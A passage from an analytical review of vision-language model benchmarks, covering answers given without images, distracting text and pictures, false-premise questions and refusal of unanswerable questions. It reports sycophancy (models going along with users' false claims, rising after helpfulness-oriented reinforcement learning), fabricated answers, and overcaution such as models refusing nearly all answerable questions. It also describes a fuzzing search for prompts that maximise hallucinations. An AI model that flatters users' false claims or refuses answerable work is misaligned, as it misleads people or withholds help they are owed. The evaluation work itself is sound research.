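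The paper also reports how many questions three models answered correctly without images on three benchmarks, and the scores below are calculated from those counts. MedXpertQA-MM contains medical questions, and MicroVQA contains questions about microscope images.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% |
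| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |

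Asadi and colleagues state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. In these counts, Gemini 3 Pro is an exception on two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for example, its accuracy was 32.1% without images, and adding them raised it by 36.7 points. The counts may come from a different run, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

### Removing the image silently or asking for a guess

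Benchmark developers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with silent removal, in which the model isn't told that the image is gone, using GPT-5.1. In their guessing prompt, they also asked the model to give a reason. Accuracy was lower with this prompt than with silent removal on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher with silent removal in 23 subjects, higher with the guessing prompt in five, and tied in two.

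They infer that a model has at least two ways of working. When it behaves as though an image exists, it can use hidden patterns in the questions, but it is more conservative when explicitly asked to guess. If so, the usual check misses some of the questions that models can answer without images.

The practical warning holds whatever the cause, but the evidence that models work in two different ways is weak. The guessing prompt told the model that the image was missing, but it also asked for a reason. Other small changes in wording also affect accuracy without images. For example, naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, perhaps because the model had learned patterns typical of those datasets. A better control would mention the missing image but leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

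### A text-only model that beat radiologists

To see how far such patterns could go, Asadi and colleagues trained a model that could not receive images. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the leading multimodal models they compared it with and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that resembled those of models with access to the X-rays.

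Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it had probably not seen the test. Its advantage over the radiologists was training on 100,000 questions of the same kind. From these it could learn which wording or set of options tended to go with which answer, something a radiologist would have no reason to study.

The top-ranked model was a text-only one built for the purpose, so its rank is not evidence about how well the leading models interpret images. Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, treats this result as a sign that something is deeply wrong, which is certainly true of the test if a program can rank first without seeing an X-ray.

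### The B-Clean correction

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for repairing existing benchmarks. First, every model in the comparison answers all the questions without images. The researchers then delete each question that at least one model got right, and test the models with images on the rest. They can also train a text-only model on the deleted questions and any available training set, and delete any questions it gets right.

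Without the optional step, B-Clean removed 74% to 77% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. Accuracy with images then fell sharply in most cases. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA dropped from 61.5% to 15.4%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MMMU-Pro hardly changed, going from 68.0% to 68.2%.

Lucky guesses account for much of what B-Clean deletes. If three models guessed independently on a four-option question, there would be a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³) that at least one was right. B-Clean would therefore delete more than half of a benchmark whose text contained no clues. With five options, as in MicroVQA, it would delete 49%.

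The remaining questions are also an unusual selection. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The filter keeps only the questions every model got wrong, so it favours those whose text points to a wrong option and those with a mistake in the answer key. It may also delete easy questions more often than hard ones. The fall in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much the models had relied on text.

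Asadi and colleagues recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, but the margins were small. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by eight points before cleaning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro led by about five questions out of 428 afterward. The loss of GPT-5.1's lead is a more substantial finding than the change in order.

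### Flawed tests or models that ignore images?

An unsigned essay, *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026), argues that high accuracy without images shows a weakness in the benchmarks and says nothing about the models' vision. Researchers had found the same weakness in visual question answering tests about a decade earlier, when models learned which answers usually followed which questions.

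If a model can answer a question from the text, its success without the image doesn't show whether it uses the image when there is one. Ahmed and colleagues compared the accuracy of five commercial models with and without images in ten domains. The gain from the image ranged from 1.2 percentage points in one domain to 77.3 in another, which would be impossible if the models generally ignored images. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images. To find out whether a model relies on an image, researchers need to change the image so that the right answer changes, as in the tests with the pirate and the eagle.

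The essay's argument doesn't apply to the Phantom-0 results, however, because those questions had no answer options and no answer key. A good reply would have pointed out that the image was missing.

The essay also predicts that the problem will get worse, because models with more knowledge can answer more questions from text alone, but the Gemini results don't fit this. Gemini 3 Pro was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro without images on all three benchmarks in the table, and more accurate with them. One pair of models isn't enough to refute the prediction, and Gemini 3 Pro might have declined to answer more often when it had no image.

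### Blank and mismatched images

Later studies replaced the image with a black or unrelated one instead of removing it. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3. It paired each question with the right image, a different image from the same domain, an image from another domain, and a black image. Mirage rates ranged from 57.3% to 75.0%.

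These rates are considerably worse than those on Phantom-0, although the numbers look similar. Miah and colleagues divide by all inputs, including the quarter with the right image, so the highest possible rate is 75%. Multiplying by 4/3 gives the share of blank or unrelated images for which the model answered anyway. Even the best of the 14 models answered for about 76% of these images, and the worst answered for all of them.

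When the prompt also asked the models to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank, the stronger ones corrected many of these errors. Qwen2.5-VL-72B classified 88.7% of all inputs correctly, while weaker models still labeled most inputs as related. The stronger models could evidently distinguish these inputs, which supports the view that an ordinary question presumes a relevant image and that they tend not to check this.

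A reply that correctly describes an unrelated image should not count as a mirage, so Ahmed and colleagues gave their judge model a caption of the image. The ten open models they tested still had mirage rates between 45.0% and 88.2% on blank and wrong images.

They trace the behaviour to the way models learn. With A for the answer, V for the image and Q for the question, the lowest average training loss that a model can reach while ignoring the image exceeds the lowest loss with the image by

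H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H is entropy. Suppose the wording alone makes "yes" the right answer 90% of the time, and the image always settles the question. The difference is then 0.33, compared with 0.69 if "yes" and "no" were equally likely. The more the wording gives away, the less a model loses by ignoring the image. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or wrong images, so the loss doesn't penalise any particular reply to them.

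An experiment supports the second part of this account. Fine-tuning on blank and wrong images, with refusals as the target answers, reduced the mirage rates to between 2.9% and 18.1%, but also caused some false refusals. Training that only taught a model to favour the right image over wrong ones barely changed the rate. The first method's success doesn't prove the cause, though, because new examples can correct a habit whatever first caused it.

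### Looking for mirages inside the model

A model might also rely on an imagined scene when a real image is present, but its output alone wouldn't reveal this. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Activations are the numbers that a model's layers compute, and the study used probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict a label from them.

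Obtaining the labels is difficult. The researchers ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts). They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if the reply without the image expressed uncertainty or said it could not answer. They excluded cases where the model answered both times but the replies differed.

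The labels describe how a model behaves without an image more than how it uses an image it has. Suppose a model examines a healthy chest X-ray and correctly calls it normal. If it would also have said "normal" in similar words without the X-ray, the label is "mirage-like", even though the model used the image. The other label can also mislead, because a model may report that an image is missing and still ignore one that is present.

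To stop the probes from relying on a question's topic, Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. They trained the probes on one example of each label from every set whose versions led to both labels. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on the words of the replies. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Benchmark | Paired examples | Linear probe | Word classifier |
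|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis | VQA-RAD | 98 | 75.0% | 61.9% |
| Ovis | MMMU-Pro | 48 | 65.0% | 57.7% |
| Ovis | MedXpertQA | 18 | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen | VQA-RAD | 222 | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen | MMMU-Pro | 314 | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| Qwen | MedXpertQA | 202 | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The probes did better than the word classifier, but the samples are small and so are some of the margins. Another type of probe, which used the difference between activations with and without the image, was up to 98% accurate. But the labels also come from comparing the two conditions, so the probe may have detected little more than the model's tendency to decline to answer when it had no image.

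Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that models produce mirages either by answering from the text and ignoring the image, or by forming an internal representation of a false image and answering from that. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the short questions contain few clues and a model would have more need to imagine an image. But when they sorted the other benchmarks' questions by whether a person would need the image, probes trained on either group did no better than before. They present this explanation as a hypothesis and describe their results as correlational. A stronger test would alter the activations that the probe identifies and check whether the model's answers then depend more on the image.

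## How does irrelevant material in the input affect the answer?

Some inputs contain enough evidence to answer the question, along with irrelevant material. A user may upload two photographs and ask about only one, or a search tool may add a paragraph on another subject to the prompt. The extra material should not change the answer, but it lowers the accuracy of most models researchers have tested. Text that is false or contradicts the image usually lowers accuracy more than text that is only irrelevant.

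### Losing accuracy or copying the distractor

Goyal and Das (2026), in *ENTRAP-VL*, separate relevance from truth. One of their images shows a running dog, and the question is what the dog is doing. They combine it with several kinds of statement:

- "The dog has golden fur" is true of the image.
- "The dog's fur is black" contradicts the image, but could be true of another dog.
- "Dogs cannot bark" is about dogs but false everywhere.
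- "Water boils at 100°C" is true and irrelevant.
- "Electric vehicles can fly" is false and irrelevant.

Goyal and Das study contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model's output to move towards whatever is in the prompt, whether or not it is relevant or true. A fall in accuracy alone does not show entrainment. Suppose adding the word "water" to the dog question lowers the probability of "running" from 90% to 60%. If those 30 points go to "water", the model is copying the distractor, but if they go to "jumping", the extra word has disturbed the model without being copied. They chose one-word distractors that are always wrong answers, because otherwise a copied word could pass for a correct answer.

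The dataset has 1,500 items. In 800 of them, the image and question stay the same and the accompanying text varies across eight conditions. In the other 700, the question needs only general knowledge and the image varies. For example, a question about a large grey animal with a trunk and tusks comes with a picture of an elephant, a rhinoceros or a truck. Comparing each answer with the one the model gives without the picture shows how much the picture influenced it.

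Goyal and Das's dataset can be used to measure entrainment in vision-language models, but they did not test any models, so it is not evidence that entrainment occurs in them. The evidence they cite comes from text-only models. Niu and colleagues found that these models raise the probability of words that have already appeared in the prompt, even random ones, and that the effect is stronger for false statements than for true ones.

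### Unrelated pictures and misleading hints

Most studies measure only accuracy. In their AAAI-26 conference paper *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 8,100 samples by adding distractions to ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. They used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of landscapes, abstract art and everyday objects, and GPT-3.5 Turbo to write misleading or irrelevant hints. They tested open models from the LLaVA, InternVL2, Qwen and other families, as well as GPT-4o and three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. All of these models date from 2023 to 2025.

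The table gives averages calculated from the published results of the 15 models with a score on the undistracted questions.

| Distraction | Average change in accuracy (points) | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Picture added to a question without one | −1.5 | −5.9 to +0.6 |
| Picture inserted beside a relevant one | −0.3 | −4.6 to +6.6 |
| Hint added to a question without one | −5.1 | −9.1 to −0.4 |
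| Text inserted into a useful hint | −2.5 | −8.3 to −1.0 |

Added hints hurt performance most. The small average effect of inserted pictures is misleading, because three 7-billion-parameter models each gained more than six points while the other 12 models lost about two points on average. An unrelated picture can't help answer a science question, so these gains probably come from another difference between the two conditions, such as the format of the replies.

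Liu and colleagues conclude that text distracts models more than pictures do, but the text hints could be false or misleading, whereas a generated landscape doesn't contradict anything. In their breakdown by hint type for one reasoning model, VL-Rethinker, contradictory hints lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, misleading hints by 2.9 and irrelevant hints by 1.3, while non sequiturs had no effect. These drops are too small to average out to the model's 5.75-point drop in the main results, so the two analyses probably scored the answers differently. The ranking still suggests that much of the damage came from the content of the hints rather than the presence of extra text.

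The result also reversed on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real-world images. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 62.1% with extra text and to 57.0% with an unrelated image. LLaVA also lost more from images, and GPT-4o lost about three points from either. This may be because a second image matters more when the answer depends heavily on the first. Some of the models had also trained on ScienceQA, and irrelevant material is unlikely to change an answer that a model has memorized.

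Liu and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling Qwen2-VL 2B to ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy on questions with an added picture from 63.3% to 73.8%. But it had also scored 63.3% without the picture, so the instruction must have helped in some way other than removing a distraction. The same instruction slightly lowered the 7B version's accuracy. An image encoder trained to withstand deliberately misleading images made almost no difference.

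Fine-tuning LLaVA 7B on examples with distractors raised its accuracy on questions with added pictures from 51.5% to 64.6%. In the main test, added pictures had lowered its accuracy by only about three points, so most of the gain probably came from practice on this kind of question.

### Questions with a false premise

A question can contradict the image. If a photograph shows a dog surfing and the user asks what colour the ball is, the image contains enough evidence for the model to reply that there is no ball, instead of making up an answer such as "green".

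Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, built a dataset of 20,000 such questions, called MMMC. They took images and questions from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, and used GPT-4o-mini to replace an object, attribute or relationship in each question with one that the image contradicts. People then checked the results. The researchers measured how often a model's answer accepted the false premise, and compared three remedies:

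- **Prompting:** they told the model to check whether the image contained the things mentioned in the question before answering.
- **Supervised fine-tuning:** they trained the model on 10,000 questions with example answers that corrected the premise.
- **Reinforcement learning:** they gave the model a reward of +1 if its answer had the same meaning as the example answer and −1 if it didn't.

The table shows the share of 2,000 test answers that accepted the false premise, as judged by GPT-4o. Llama 3.3 70B also judged the answers, but it had assigned the rewards in training, so GPT-4o's labels are the more independent check.

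| Model | No remedy | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 57.0% | not tested | not tested |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6% | 69.5% | 70.3% | 57.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 83.6% | 84.7% | 52.3% | 29.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.0% | 50.0% | 42.8% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6% | 60.0% | 32.8% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0% | 37.4% | 32.0% | 20.5% |

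Prompting clearly helped two models but made Qwen2-VL-2B much worse. For LLaVA-v1.5, whether prompting helped depended on the judge, with the rate falling from 93.3% to 87.0% under the Llama judge. Reinforcement learning gave the lowest rates for every model trained with it, but its results varied more between training runs.

InstructBLIP's lower hallucination rate is misleading. During reinforcement learning, its answers became long, repetitive and irrelevant, and its average quality score fell from 1.85 to 1.48 out of 4. Answers unrelated to the question don't accept its false premise, so the hallucination rate falls even though the answers are useless. The training also reduced InstructBLIP's performance on two other benchmarks by about three-quarters, while Qwen2-VL-7B's performance elsewhere barely changed.

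Every question in MMMC has a false premise, so a model that replied "the image doesn't show that" to everything would have a hallucination rate of zero. Stable scores on ordinary benchmarks are some evidence that Qwen2-VL-7B had not learned to do this. A stricter test would include questions that the model should still answer, such as the MMOOC questions whose misleading premise doesn't affect the answer.

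### Long prompts and leading questions

Fuzzing is a software testing method that feeds a program many altered inputs to find ones that make it fail. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* applies this method to images and prompts. The text alterations include adding irrelevant sentences or many redundant instructions, mentioning a wrong answer only to deny it, and citing an expert who supports a wrong claim. The image alterations include adding stickers, logos and extra pictures. An automatic search keeps the combinations that cause the most hallucinations, so the results are closer to a worst case than to everyday use.

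The context test measures whether a model distorts information in the prompt, for example by reporting cancer when the prompt states that the patient has tuberculosis. The suggestion test measures sycophancy, or going along with a user's false claim, for example when the user asks how serious the cancer is in a scan that shows none. The table gives hallucination rates before and after alterations chosen by a step-by-step search.

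| Model | Context, original | Context, altered | Suggestion, original | Suggestion, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1% | 30.7% | 21.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.7% | 48.8% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.9% | 73.5% | 34.0% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.9% | 74.7% | 25.5% | 56.5% |

The four models had similar rates on the original context test, but altering the suggestions hardly changed GPT-5.2's rate and roughly tripled those of Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B. The altered suggestions also had little effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but a second search, based on reinforcement learning, raised its rate to 38.0%. GPT-5.2's rate stayed about the same under that search too.

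GPT-5.2 was not fully resistant, however. Its rate on the suggestion test rose to 45.0% in another setting, which the paper calls dynamic evaluation. The searches were meant to find the most harmful alterations but evidently missed some that worked on GPT-5.2. Its hallucination rate on questions about objects also nearly doubled under the step-by-step search, from 22.6% to 44.4%.

These results don't show how much harm irrelevant text does by itself, because the search combined it with false claims, altered images and other changes. The alterations made the average prompt about 17 times longer. Some may have helped, since GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on unanswerable questions, such as the last digit of pi, fell from 85.5% to 16.5%. One alteration adds instructions such as to answer only from visible content, which may explain the drop. The scoring also agreed with human labels on only 74%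 of the answers in a separate check.

### Do larger models and reasoning models resist distraction better?

Larger models usually lost less accuracy in Liu and colleagues' tests. Added hints lowered the accuracy of InternVL2 by 7.3 points at 1 billion parameters and 9.1 at 2 billion, but by only 1.2 at 8 billion and 2.4 at 26 billion. For LLaVA, the drop shrank from 5.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 2.0 at 34 billion. Both families' training data included ScienceQA, so larger models may also have memorized more of the answers.

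Size did not help in the same way when the user's question was wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' tests without a remedy, Qwen2-VL-7B accepted more false premises than the 2B version, and GPT-4o accepted more than either. On the original suggestion test in the fuzzing study, the rate was 51.5% for LLaVA-v1.6-34B and 20.5% for a 13B version. A larger model may be better at ignoring an unrelated sentence but no more likely to contradict the user, although these comparisons cover only a few models. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models can also do worse without any added distractions, on some types of question in all four model families tested.

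The evidence on reasoning models is mixed too. In the AAAI study, added hints lowered the scores of VL-Rethinker and MM-EUREKA by 5.8 and 6.7 points, only slightly less than the 7.0-point drop for Qwen2.5-VL, a general model of the same size. The most robust model lost only 0.4 points. The paper calls it "GPT-o4 mini" in the text and "GPT-4o mini" in the results table, but describes it as a reasoning model, so it was probably o4-mini. Its accuracy without distractions was already about 97%, which suggests that the questions were easy for it.

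In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) studied how distractions affect the reasoning itself. They tested four open reasoning models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on object recognition and visual mathematics. To compare longer and shorter reasoning on the same questions, they generated five answers to each question, ranked them by length and calculated the accuracy at each rank.

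Adding objects to the image lowered accuracy at every reasoning length but did not make the models reason for longer. Adding irrelevant sentences to a mathematics problem did make them reason for longer, and much of the loss in accuracy came with the longer reasoning. Text inside the image had an effect similar to that of added objects. Bae and colleagues infer that the effect depends on whether the distraction is in the image or the prompt. But in the mathematics test, the distracting text was handwritten formulas in the images and full sentences in the prompts, so its content also differed.

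The models' written reasoning suggests how the added objects interfere. As the number of distractors grew, the models mentioned about the same number of visual features, but a larger share of them belonged to the distractors. Accuracy was lower when this share was higher. Prompting the models to focus on the main object and reason from its features reduced the problem.

The type of object also mattered. In recognition tasks, objects associated with a different answer did the most harm. For example, a bird cage was harmful beside a vehicle but did little or no harm beside a bird. In mathematics, unrelated tables did more harm than extra geometric figures. Bae and colleagues suggest that the tables were the least familiar additions. They didn't compare the reasoning models with ordinary ones, so their results show that reasoning models are vulnerable, but not whether they are more or less vulnerable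 than ordinary models.

The fuzzing study made a more direct comparison by testing two versions of MiMo-VL-7B with and without a thinking mode. Thinking lowered the hallucination rate on the original context test by 2 to 3 points but raised it on the suggestion test by 1.5 to 4 points.

Further training can also make models more inclined to agree with users. At three of four model sizes, InternVL3.5's rate on the suggestion test was 8.5 to 10 points higher after its final stage of reinforcement learning than in its earlier instruction-tuned version, and at the fourth size it was the same. The fuzzing paper attributes such increases to rewards for helpfulness. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning had the opposite effect, because the reward penalised answers that accepted a false premise.

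## Do vision-language models refuse the right questions?

On the main benchmarks of unanswerable questions about images, most vision-language models refuse too rarely. Raising the refusal rate is easy, but it often makes a model refuse questions it could have answered. The rate also depends heavily on the form of the question. For example, a model may choose an answer from a list of wrong options but decline the same question when it is asked without the list.

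### When none of the options is right

MM-UPD, the benchmark in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, makes multiple-choice questions unsolvable in three ways. Take an invented example in which a photograph shows a horse and the question asks which animal it is:

- The right option may be missing, so that only "cow", "deer" and "goat" remain.
- The options may be incompatible with the question, such as "Tuesday", "jazz" and "12 metres".
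- The image may be incompatible with the question, for example if it shows a bowl of soup.

The researchers made 820, 919 and 356 questions of these kinds from MMBench, after removing questions that GPT-4 could answer without the image. They scored 22 models, most from 2023 and 2024, by dual accuracy, which gives credit only when a model answers both versions correctly. The model also had to be right for every rotation of the options, which makes lucky guesses rare.

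Each pair in the table gives the number for a prompt that did not mention declining, then the number for a prompt with instructions on how to reply if no option was right or the image was irrelevant. Ordinary accuracy is measured on the normal versions of the questions in the next column. The averages are calculated from the published results.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Right option missing | Incompatible options | Incompatible image |
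|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 45.6% → 59.3% | 56.1% → 68.0% | 65.2% → 66.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 47.8% → 52.3% | 57.7% → 60.5% | 69.1% → 68.3% |
| InternVL2-40B | 91.1% | 43.5% → 67.9% | 45.0% → 75.7% | 42.7% → 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.7% | 32.2% → 58.5% | 46.1% → 70.4% | 71.1% → 79.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.0% | 4.5% → 25.9% | 5.5% → 27.1% | 2.5% → 47.8% |
| CogVLM2-19B | 84.0% | 0.0% → 44.5% | 0.1% → 58.2% | 0.0% → 42.7% |
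| Average of 22 models | 80.4% | 19.4% → 38.3% | 23.3% → 48.5% | 26.5% → 50.2% |

Some of the low initial scores are due to the prompt. A list of options implies that one of them is right, and many people would also choose the closest one in an exam. CogVLM2 rose from near 0% to between 43% and 58% once it had a way to say that a question was unsolvable, which shows that it could often identify such questions. But even with the instruction, the average model failed on about half the pairs or more.

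Questions with the correct option missing were the hardest on average. The remaining options are plausible, so the model has to check each one against the image, whereas an option like "Tuesday" is obviously wrong when the question asks for an animal. Hasanov and colleagues used MM-UPD to test steering a model's internal features towards abstention, which also helped less on these questions.

*VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz et al., 2025) tested the effect of answer options more directly by asking models the same questions with and without them. Its 1,500 questions concern 300 images of surreal scenes, animals fused with objects, and fictional or mythological figures. One question is what a mechanical horse consumes to keep its machinery running. Each question has four options, all wrong, and the model can reply "5" under either prompt if the answer is uncertain. Averaged over the three kinds of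 image, removing the options raised GPT-4o's abstention rate from 60% to 84%, GPT-4.1's from 25% to 70% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24% to 59%.

The direction of the effect is clear, but the rates depend on debatable labels. For example, a model could reasonably use mythology to answer a question about how Zeus generates electricity. Some replies that counted as answers also rejected the question, with justifications such as "The premise of the question is nonsensical".

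### Free-form questions

Without a list of options, the model can simply explain what is missing. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MoHoBench*, tested whether models do this on 12,158 free-form questions about 2,334 images. The questions are of four types:

- Some need context from outside the image, such as why elephants have gathered by the water.
- Some have a false premise, such as a blizzard in a scene without snow.
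- Some are subjective or philosophical, such as whether a scene evokes the interconnectedness of all living beings.
- Some are too vague, referring for example only to "the thing".

On average, the 28 models refused 21.3% of the questions, with rates ranging from 7.4% for QVQ-72B to 55.3% for Llama-3.2-90B-Vision. A judge model also counted indirect refusals, such as "This is a complex question", and agreed with people on 91.43% of a sample.

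The average is low partly because of how the researchers selected the questions. Five strong models, including o1 and GPT-4o, first tried a larger set, and the researchers kept only questions that at least three of them attempted to answer. No more than two of the five could have refused a given retained question, so their average refusal rate on the retained questions in that run was at most 40%. Because the benchmark selects for questions that strong models tend to answer, the 21.3% average is not an estimate of how often models refuse unanswerable questions in general.

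Models most often refused questions with false premises or missing context. Most models refused fewer than 5% of the subjective questions, which make up a third of the benchmark. Answering a subjective question is the least convincing example of failure, because a model can give an opinion about the mood of a scene without making a false claim about the image.

Damaging the images often made the models more willing to answer, even though it left them with worse evidence. In a test of five models on 1,000 of the questions, random noise generally lowered the refusal rate, while reducing the contrast had mixed effects. The researchers suspect that what remains visible in a noisy image makes the model overconfident.

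### Refusing almost everything

In VisionTrap, LLaVA 7B correctly declined 96.7% of the unanswerable questions when given no answer options, the highest rate of the four models. But when Saadat and colleagues used the same prompt with 1,000 ordinary, answerable questions from VQA v2, it declined 97.2% of those too, so it was refusing almost every question. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate of correct refusals, 60%, but it declined only 15% of the answerable questions, so its refusals depended much more on whether the question was answerable.

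The prompt may have caused LLaVA's result. The version without options still included the instruction to "just write the option number", and the only number it contained was 5, the code for an uncertain answer. A model that followed the format literally would reply "5" to everything. When the prompt did include options, LLaVA mostly chose the first one and abstained about 2% of the time. Neither result is much evidence of whether LLaVA could recognise an unanswerable question.

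Fine-tuning can also produce refusals without much sign of understanding. Zhu, Duan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on example refusals mixed with ordinary training data, which raised its refusal rate on MoHoBench from 28.9% to 98.9%. The score for its reasons fell from 7.0 to 3.1 out of 10, where 1 to 3 means the model gave no reason. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, did not always lower the score. It raised InternVL2.5-2B's refusal rate from 14.3% to 89.5%, and the model's reasons scored slightly higher than before.

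MoHoBench contains no answerable questions, so these rates don't measure how many false refusals the training caused. Qwen's accuracy on MMMU, a multiple-choice test of specialist knowledge, fell only from 50.9% to 49.8%, which suggests that it still answered questions in that format. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* that refusing an unanswerable question doesn't necessarily mean the model noticed the missing evidence, because it may refuse for safety reasons or without stating a reason.

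### Testing both kinds of question together

MMOOC, from July 2026, can reveal both forced answers and false refusals because it has five categories of unanswerable question and three of answerable ones. Questions are yes/no, multiple-choice or open-ended. In one answerable category, the story in the prompt doesn't match the image. For example, the prompt might mention a formal dinner while the image shows a beach, but the model can still say what is on the table.

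Zhu and colleagues (not the MoHoBench team) had Qwen3.5-122B, GPT-4o and o1 write many of the questions. They added questions written by people and others made by shuffling the images and questions in existing benchmarks. They kept a generated item only if GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all agreed on whether it was answerable, and people then reviewed the remaining items. All four models were among the 18 tested. Having helped write or filter the questions may have given them an advantage, though o3 didn't do especially well.

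Three other models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged the replies. On 2,000 replies, the judges agreed with people 96.78% of the time on whether a reply was a refusal and 89.34% on the quality of the reasons. This agreement is good support for the refusal rates and somewhat weaker support for the scores that also include the quality of the reasons.

Each result is probably based on far fewer questions than the benchmark's total of more than 41,000. Almost every published rate is a multiple of 2%, as it would be if each model had answered 50 questions per category and format. A rate of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so small differences between models in a single category mean little.

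### Four model families compared

The table averages the published rates over the five unanswerable and three answerable categories. A model that refused the right questions would have high rates throughout.

| Model | Unanswerable, refused: yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Answerable, correct: yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 56% | 66% | 80% | 90% | 70% |
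| Gemma 4 31B | 48% | 50% | 62% | 71% | 90% | 75% |
| o1 | 54% | 40% | 51% | 67% | 85% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19% | 20% | 17% | 63% | 64% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26% | 7% | 24% | 75% | 51% | 27% |

The two Gemma models had the best overall balance of refusals and accuracy. Both refused more of the unanswerable questions overall than o1 and were more accurate on the answerable ones. This is consistent with the paper's description of o1 as the strongest closed model, since the Gemma models are open. Gemma 4 26B still failed to refuse a third of the unanswerable open-ended questions and more than half of the yes/no ones.

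Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did badly on both answerable and unanswerable questions. This is harder to explain, because a model that refuses too readily should do well on the unanswerable ones, and one that always answers should do well on the answerable ones. The appendix gives accuracy and a score for the reasoning on answerable questions, but it doesn't separate refusals, wrong answers and replies in the wrong format.

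On yes/no questions with a mismatched story, Claude was 58% accurate, but the judges scored its reasoning at 87%. Many replies were probably sensible but did not match the answer key, for example because Claude objected to the story instead of saying "yes" or "no". On open-ended questions, its accuracy averaged 27% and its reasoning score 33%, so a strict answer key can't explain most of the failures there.

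Poor vision is also an unlikely explanation. Claude was 22% accurate on open-ended questions with a misleading premise, while Qwen3-VL-2B, a far smaller model, was 68% accurate. False refusals may account for some failures, but a model that refused most answerable questions would probably refuse more than 24% of the unanswerable ones. A technical fault, such as empty or cut-off replies, could lower the scores on both halves, but the published results don't show whether this happened.

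Gemini's results are similarly odd. In 12 of the 15 combinations of category and format, the score for its reasons was lower than its refusal rate, whereas for most models it was usually higher. Many of its recorded refusals must therefore have had poor reasons or none. One of the three exceptions has the same three values as Llama 4 Maverick's result in that category, so it may be a copying error.

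Both models refused much more often in a separate test with shuffled images. When open-ended questions were paired with an unrelated picture, Gemini refused 82% of the time and Claude 70%, close to the 74% average for all 18 models. Both could evidently refuse when the mismatch was obvious, so their scores in the main test are weak evidence that they are generally unable to refuse.

### Size and general ability

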